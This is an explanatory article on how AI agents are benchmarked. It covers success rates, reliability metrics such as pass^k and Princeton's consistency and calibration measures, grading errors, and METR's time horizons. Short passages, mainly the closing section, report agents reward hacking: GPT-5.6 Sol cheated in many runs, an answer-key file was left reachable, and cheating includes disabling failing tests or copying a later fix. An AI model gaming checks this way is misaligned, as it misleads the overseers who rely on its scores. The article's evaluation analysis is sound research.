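The next table gives a recent high score on each benchmark. The first two scores come from R&D World. The DeepSWE score is Meta's own, as listed in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. The last two are for Anthropic's November model and come from IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

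| Benchmark | Tasks | Basis of the score | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Tests from the original pull request | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | Tests from the original pull request | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | New tests of the program's behaviour | 79.0% (Muse Wonder) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Tests and maintainers' criteria | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
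| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | Partial credit on very long tasks | 69.9% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

On the first three benchmarks, the percentages are the share of attempts that passed. On FrontierCode, the percentage is an average score, and an attempt that meets all the blocking criteria can score as little as 70%. Fable 5.2's average of 49.1% therefore means that it met all those criteria in somewhere between 49% and 70% of its attempts.

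The choice of benchmark can also change how models rank. Meta's Muse Wonder has the highest listed score on DeepSWE 1.1, but it scored 24.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, far behind Opus 5.5. Either Muse Wonder is much better at making code work than at making it fit the project, or it scored higher in Meta's own test than it would have in an outside one.

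## How can reliability be measured separately from the success rate?

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times. Agent A always solves the same seven and never solves the other three. Agent B solves every task 70% of the time. An ordinary leaderboard would rank them level, but repeated runs show how different they are:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
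| pass^4 (all four runs succeed) | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| pass@4 (at least one of four runs succeeds) | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

For agent B, pass^4 is 0.7⁴ and pass@4 is 1 − 0.3⁴. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. A task scores 1 when all its runs end the same way and 0 when half of them succeed.

Agent B is more useful when a program can check the result, because a developer can run it four times and keep an attempt that passes. Without a check, the developer doesn't know which attempt to keep. Agent A is better for work that comes up repeatedly, because its users can learn which tasks to give it. For a single task of an unfamiliar kind, the two agents are equally likely to succeed.

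In practice, researchers have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs at a task succeed, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. In symbols, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n:

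pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Researchers then average the results over all tasks. The score depends heavily on k: even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^20 of only 0.82. Researchers can instead fix the success rate at 50% or 80% and measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete at that rate, which is called its time horizon.

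### τ-bench and its grading errors

Researchers already used pass@k for code, where they can run tests to pick out a good attempt. *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where every customer needs a correct result the first time. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets database tools and a policy document, and talks to a customer played by a language model with hidden instructions.

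In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, and she prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and process the return. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The correct result is the same in every run, although the customer's wording varies.

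GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, solved 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every retail task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o was somewhere between agents A and B, solving some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

In a 2025 review cited by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A wrong answer key can distort reliability measures. An agent that does such a task correctly every time is marked as failing every time, which lowers its success rate but counts as perfect consistency.

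Comparing databases also misses some errors. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves the correct final state. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor, whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. On such a task, an agent that correctly refuses a request leaves the database in the same state as one that gives up.

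### Twelve measures of reliability

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it cannot do the tasks at all. Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, wanted measures that would separate reliability from ability. They reviewed how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries assess safety-critical systems, and found four recurring concerns:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions.
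- **Robustness:** whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how much harm its failures cause.

They defined twelve metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
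| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average spread in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their mean |
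| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal success rate (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when field names and data formats change |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, among runs with similar confidence |
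| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of all success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

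Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check, so its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. Another agent might report 40% after every success and 30% after every failure. It is poorly calibrated, but a user could find every failure by reviewing the results with confidence below 35%. The Brier score combines both.

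The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave out the safety dimension because an average would hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and causes the worst kind of harm in the other 1% scores 0.99. They report safety separately and recommend treating it as a hard limit.

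Even the separate safety score can look too reassuring. One agent on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, scores 0.97 for safety even though it broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity just over half the maximum.

The formula for outcome consistency comes from the final version of the paper, published at the ICML conference. An error in an earlier preprint reduced the score to zero for any task whose runs did not all end the same way. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in three. The corrected formula gives the first agent 0.36 and the second 0.04. Outcome consistency figures from the preprint are therefore too low.

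### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that passed Cuadron's review and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, reading files and calculation. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the random choice of tokens, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers.

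To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also changed date formats and field names, and injected timeouts and server errors into tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to check the trajectories for violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

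Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where, according to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, success rates ranged from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Consistency improved little. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and small models were often as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can find more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. Agents tended to take the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Their token use also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

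Rewording the prompt reduced the success rate by 4% to 24% of its normal value, depending on the agent. The drop was larger on GAIA, probably because a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search. A language model wrote the reworded prompts, so a few may also have changed the task.

Tool failures and format changes made little difference to most agents. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical faults but not with new wording. However, the fault test may have been too easy. It triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test program itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the program ran that way, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent.

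Calibration improved clearly, particularly in Claude models, although most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across agents. The agent with the highest success rate scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, so users could not have relied on its confidence to decide which results to check.

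The newest models also broke fewer rules. The worst agent broke no rules in 67% of tasks, and the best in 99%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

### How strong the evidence is

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. One of them, τ-bench, has 26 tasks, so a single task changes an agent's success rate by almost four percentage points. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison between two similar models.

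Five runs per task are also too few to measure outcome consistency accurately, and the error makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B has a true outcome consistency of 0.16, but in a set of five runs it will often succeed four or five times by luck, which looks fairly consistent. Its expected score from five runs is 0.33, about twice the true value. Princeton explains that the metric is meant to describe the observed runs, which is a reasonable choice, but this means the score is not an estimate of how the agent will behave in future.

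Each benchmark used only one scaffold, and a scaffold can create or hide unreliability. The Princeton team found that a missing software component in its GAIA scaffold had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. This bug would have lowered the success rate but raised outcome consistency, because agents failed those tasks every time. The team fixed it before the final version. It also closed three routes agents could use to reach the answers, including a file that contained the answer key.

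The safety results depend on judgments by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about much newer models. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to have people validate the judgments. The fall in violations is large enough to be believable, but it would be unwise to rely on small differences in the safety scores.

### Consistency in the newest models

The newest models in the Princeton tests are from May 2026. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on a much larger benchmark of 507 tasks from online retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, and a program checks the final database. Each of the 18 models attempted every task 20 times.

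The next table divides the 507 tasks by how often the agent solved them.

| Model | Success rate | Solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 differ much like agents A and B. Their success rates are within one percentage point of each other, but Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt and Kimi K3 only 68. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, so it would be the better choice for a company that could check each attempt and discard the failures.

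Counts of tasks solved in all 20 runs are a safer basis for comparison than the published pass^20 figures. For most models, Li and colleagues estimate pass^20 as (c/n)^20, where c is the number of successes in n runs, which gives partial credit for a task solved 18 or 19 times. Kimi K3 gets 17.6% this way, although it solved only 13.4% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5's figure of 47.53% matches 241 out of 507, so they seem to have calculated it differently.

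Some of the inconsistency may not come from the agents. Li and colleagues counted server errors as failed runs, so an unreliable connection would make an agent look inconsistent. The simulated customer also varied between runs and sometimes made up facts. Two language models flagged 6.3% of its replies as containing an unsupported claim or a contradiction, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The flagged share was 10% in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 2% with Claude Opus 5, which could explain a little of the difference between them.

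Many of the failures would be hard for a customer to notice. In 81% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent had used a tool that changes records and ended the conversation normally.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five runs at each of 100 difficult programming tasks written by engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but in all five runs on only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15.

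Vrdoljak and colleagues recommend Opus 5.5 to users who can make several attempts and check them, and Astra to those who need a single attempt to be right. The first recommendation is sound, but the second is doubtful because Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and Astra in 23.4%. A single attempt at an unfamiliar task is therefore, if anything, slightly more likely to be perfect with Opus 5.5. Astra's consistency becomes an advantage once users know which tasks it can do.

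The same experiment shows that a stable leaderboard score is poor evidence of a stable agent. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, but its average over the 100 tasks hardly changed between repetitions (95% interval of ±0.4 points) because good runs on some tasks cancelled out bad runs on others. All the agents may also be less consistent in use than these results suggest, because the team discarded and reran any attempt that reached the step or token limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5.

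*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared saved benchmark results with new runs. The average score hardly changed, but tasks recorded as successes tended to score lower in the new runs, and tasks recorded as failures tended to score higher. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in five new runs, only 12 passed all five.

More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. In the test by Vrdoljak and colleagues, the choice of tasks added 3 to 6 points of uncertainty to each model's score, while variation between runs added 2 points or less. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore keeps the two sources separate and warns that gaps of a few points between models may not be real.

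### Will better agents be reliable anyway?

Two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. Some people still think separate reliability measures are unnecessary, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can safely claim complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only near 100% success, a level agents will rarely reach because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

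Their own results support the objection more than this reply suggests. The six agents with the highest overall reliability on the dashboard also have the six highest success rates. This is partly because of how predictability is scored. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it becomes more "predictable" just by succeeding more often, even though it never warns anyone of a failure. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the best and worst overall scores.

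Outcome consistency also depends on the success rate, though less strongly. An agent with an average success rate of 80% cannot score below 0.36, whereas one with 50% can score 0. The overall score therefore partly reflects ability as well as reliability, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy.

The individual metrics are better evidence that reliability should be measured separately. The agent with an 80% success rate scored 0.77 for overall consistency, and another with a 28% success rate scored 0.76. The most successful agent also did no better on discrimination than some of the weakest. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 is stronger evidence still, because their success rates are almost equal and each ran every task 20 times.

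*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested the objection on agents with a high success rate. It applied four of the Princeton metrics to five OpenAI models in the Codex scaffold on CORE-Bench, where agents use a study's code to reproduce its published results. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, and the most accurate one was also the most consistent, which fits the objection. But their average stated confidence was only 32.1%, so a user who believed it would have checked almost everything, even though nearly all the work was correct.

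Another objection is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. An agent that can try several routes may cope better with obstacles than one that always follows the same route. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out or reweight any metric that does not suit the task.

### What a reliability score can support

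In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The Princeton score does not measure this probability, so an overall score of 0.87 does not mean that an agent will work properly 87% of the time or run for any particular period without an error. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent or on the range of tasks and conditions to test.

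Companies can settle those questions for a particular use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence from that exact configuration. For a refund agent, the definition of failure might include paying the right amount to a customer whose identity the agent never checked. A success rate based on the final database would miss that failure. If the company later changes the model, a prompt or a tool, it has to repeat the affected tests. Knowing when to repeat them is difficult with a product such as Devin, because its supplier can change the models behind it.

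*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes keeping the Princeton metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before testing starts. The minimums should depend on how closely a person checks the agent's work. For example, a firm that uses an agent's confidence to choose which results to review could set a minimum for discrimination. The most successful agent in the Princeton tests would probably fall below it, despite an overall reliability score of 0.85.

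## How long a task can an agent complete?

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the tasks are. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It then estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete with a 50% or 80% success rate. The 50% horizon was under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

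### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The version released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no successful human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
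3. METR chooses a scaffold for the model, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, and starts six independent runs at each task in the main set.
4. Programs and human reviewers look for cheating, and the reviewers rescore runs where necessary.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

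For a task of length t, METR predicts a probability of success of

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make a model's actual results most likely. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so four close variants count as much as two unrelated tasks.

Suppose an agent has an h of two hours and a β of 1. Its chance of completing a task is 80% if the task takes 30 minutes, 50% if it takes two hours and 20% if it takes eight hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the curve flatter and moves the two horizons further apart.

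### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent cannot reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems, because METR would count them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

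An agent with a two-hour horizon can have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Task length is measured by how long the task would take a person who is new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because the instructions contain everything needed and the work doesn't require knowing the code's history. Someone who already works on a project may do a similar job much faster.

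The tasks are also less messy than most work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are so contrived and the human times come from such a small and biased sample. METR acknowledges that none of its tasks involve other agents, and that few require careful use of a limited resource or punish a single mistake. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

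These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of someone's job. They matter less when comparing agents. If every human time were double what it should be, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the rate of growth the same. Errors that mainly affect the longest tasks are more serious because they also distort the trend.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

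In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail at longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then behaves like a radioactive sample with a half-life of h: 50% for a task of length h, 25% for 2h and 12.5% for 3h. In general,

p = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the same model as the chain of independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. Rearranging the formula gives t/h = ln(p)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 0.014 times. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of almost four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

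Claude Opus 4.6 does not fit this pattern. METR's figures, as corrected in March 2026, give it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the second is a tenth of the first instead of a third. For tasks of nearly four hours, the constant-rate model predicts an 80% success rate, while METR's curve predicts about 66%.

One reply to the model is that the failure rate may fall as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machines survive. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

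p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5. If so, an agent is most likely to go wrong early, and one that gets through the early stages has a good chance of finishing. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the decisive error in failed coding runs tended to come early.

Differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. If a quarter of tasks at every length require something the agent cannot do, it will never reach an 80% success rate at any length, even if it rarely makes mistakes on the others. GPT-5's results support this explanation, because the agent failed every attempt at a third of the tasks of similar length. Retrying can help a user when the agent failed because of an unlucky early error, but not when it lacks an ability the task requires.

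Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from how METR estimates them. Its curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Errors in the task lengths also tend to widen the gap. METR estimated the effect of these errors by adding more of them, measuring how far the horizons moved, and projecting back to what the horizons would be without any errors.

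The next table shows Opus 4.6's horizons under several curves. The adjustment for errors is rough because the same amount of added error sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, from METR's 50% horizon | 11h 59m | 3h 51m | 0.32 |
| METR's standard curve | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m | 0.10 |
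| Standard curve, adjusted for errors in task length | 7h 38m | 1h 16m | 0.17 |
| Same slope for every model, adjusted | 7h 51m | 1h 30m | 0.19 |
| Weibull, adjusted | 6h 49m | 1h 14m | 0.18 |

The adjusted curves agree fairly well, and all of them put the 80% horizon well below a third of the 50% horizon. The constant-rate model therefore seems to overstate how much more reliable Opus 4.6 becomes when given shorter tasks, but it is still useful as a rough rule for how quickly the acceptable task length shrinks as a user demands more reliability.

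### The trend and its ceiling

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the January 2026 tasks, it found faster growth in recent years, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months becomes between three and four times as long in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days becomes about 17 times as long.

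The choice of tasks affects these figures considerably. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, most of the older models it retested did worse and the newer ones did better, which made the trend steeper. The next table gives 50% horizons in minutes, before the March correction.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | 95% interval with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
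| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The intervals get wider as models improve because the suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. If an agent solves most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%.

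Opus 4.6 came close to this limit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the 95% interval for its time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of any task in the suite. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but thinks it is enough to show that her forecasts were too cautious. In January, she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year.

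METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to claims that this model had "broken" the graph, because the tasks run out only if a 50% success rate is enough, and there is still plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right, and the 80% horizon is more informative for strong models because the suite has many more tasks of the relevant length.

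### How much depends on the analysis

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR then tested other reasonable ways to analyse the data. In one test, it counted every Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A model's estimated success on day-long tasks therefore depends partly on its mistakes on tasks that take a few minutes.

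Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 depending on the curve used, and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks METR had left out of the fit, so estimating a separate slope for each model may add more noise than information.

Leaving out the publicly available tasks had a larger effect, cutting Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks that require the agent to optimise something, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the few responsible for the difference. METR attributes the drop to the large effect that a handful of tasks can have on the result.

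Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include some whose lengths METR has overestimated, which makes the best agents look better than they are. When METR treated every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours long, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

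Most of these changes lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but the new values generally stay within the published intervals. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does, often a factor of two in either direction. Small differences between models on the chart therefore mean very little, but none of these problems is nearly large enough to explain the growth from minutes to hours.

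### Why there is no 99% horizon

Marcus also complains that METR has no data for success rates of 95% or 99%, although reliability is the main weakness of these systems. For a company that can't check every result, 99% would often be a more useful standard than 50%.

METR says that measuring the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that short tasks are harder to design and to time on people. An agent with a true success rate of 99% on independent tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row, so it would take roughly 300 tasks without a failure to be confident that an agent does better than 99%. That is more than METR's whole suite, and the tasks would all have to be of similar length. They would also need to be almost free of faults, because if mistakes in their tests made 2% of them impossible, no agent could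 reach 99% without cheating.

Extrapolating from the 50% horizon doesn't give a reliable 99% horizon. For Opus 4.6, extending METR's standard curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while the constant-rate model, starting from the same 50% horizon, gives about ten minutes, or 30 times as long. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed similar trends, but a user can't work out from a growth rate how long a task can be today.

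### What METR measures now

METR updated the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is still doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond the 24 hours Cotra predicted in January, though the tasks have changed since then.

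The update also tests models on work that a program cannot easily score. They had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers judged. The models also had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse at this than people.

The results on evaluation design are less clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR set the bar lower than usefulness. Either way, the models have improved at designing evaluations but are not yet good at it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

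METR has also proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that does not depend on whether an agent passes or fails a task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it.

METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% cut takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons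 ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Unlike a fixed set of tasks, a contest like this doesn't become too easy as agents improve, and the result includes the cost of failed ideas. But it covers only one problem, and volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR used a third kind of measure, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An index can show that progress has sped up even when one benchmark is saturated, but users cannot use it to decide how long a task to give an agent.

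### Benchmark hours and working hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a rough comparison with real work by estimating how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' own tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. This estimate is crude because each month has only two points, but two hours is still far less than the working week that METR's new tasks suggest.

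Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam estimates that agents reach that rate on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Neither ratio is exact, because the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own allowance for unclear requests and faulty tools, and the projections rely on an index instead of direct measurements.

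Some of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert in the specific field might be up to ten times faster, so a four-hour METR task could take someone at OpenAI 24 minutes. But even a tenfold difference would leave the projections three or four times too long, and the messiness of real work is the most likely reason for the rest.

Success at OpenAI also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a company would have to measure the horizon on its own tasks before using it to decide what to delegate.

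## How often do agents cheat, and what does that do to the results?

Cheating, which researchers also call reward hacking, means getting a task marked as passed in a way its designers did not intend. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the agent had cheated in too many runs. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs.

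### What counts as cheating

If a benchmark includes the online shop's delivery bug, an agent cheats when it switches off the failing test or finds the shop's own later fix and copies it. Writing the wrong condition is an honest mistake. If the model remembers the fix from its training data, the score is contaminated, but the agent hasn't cheated.

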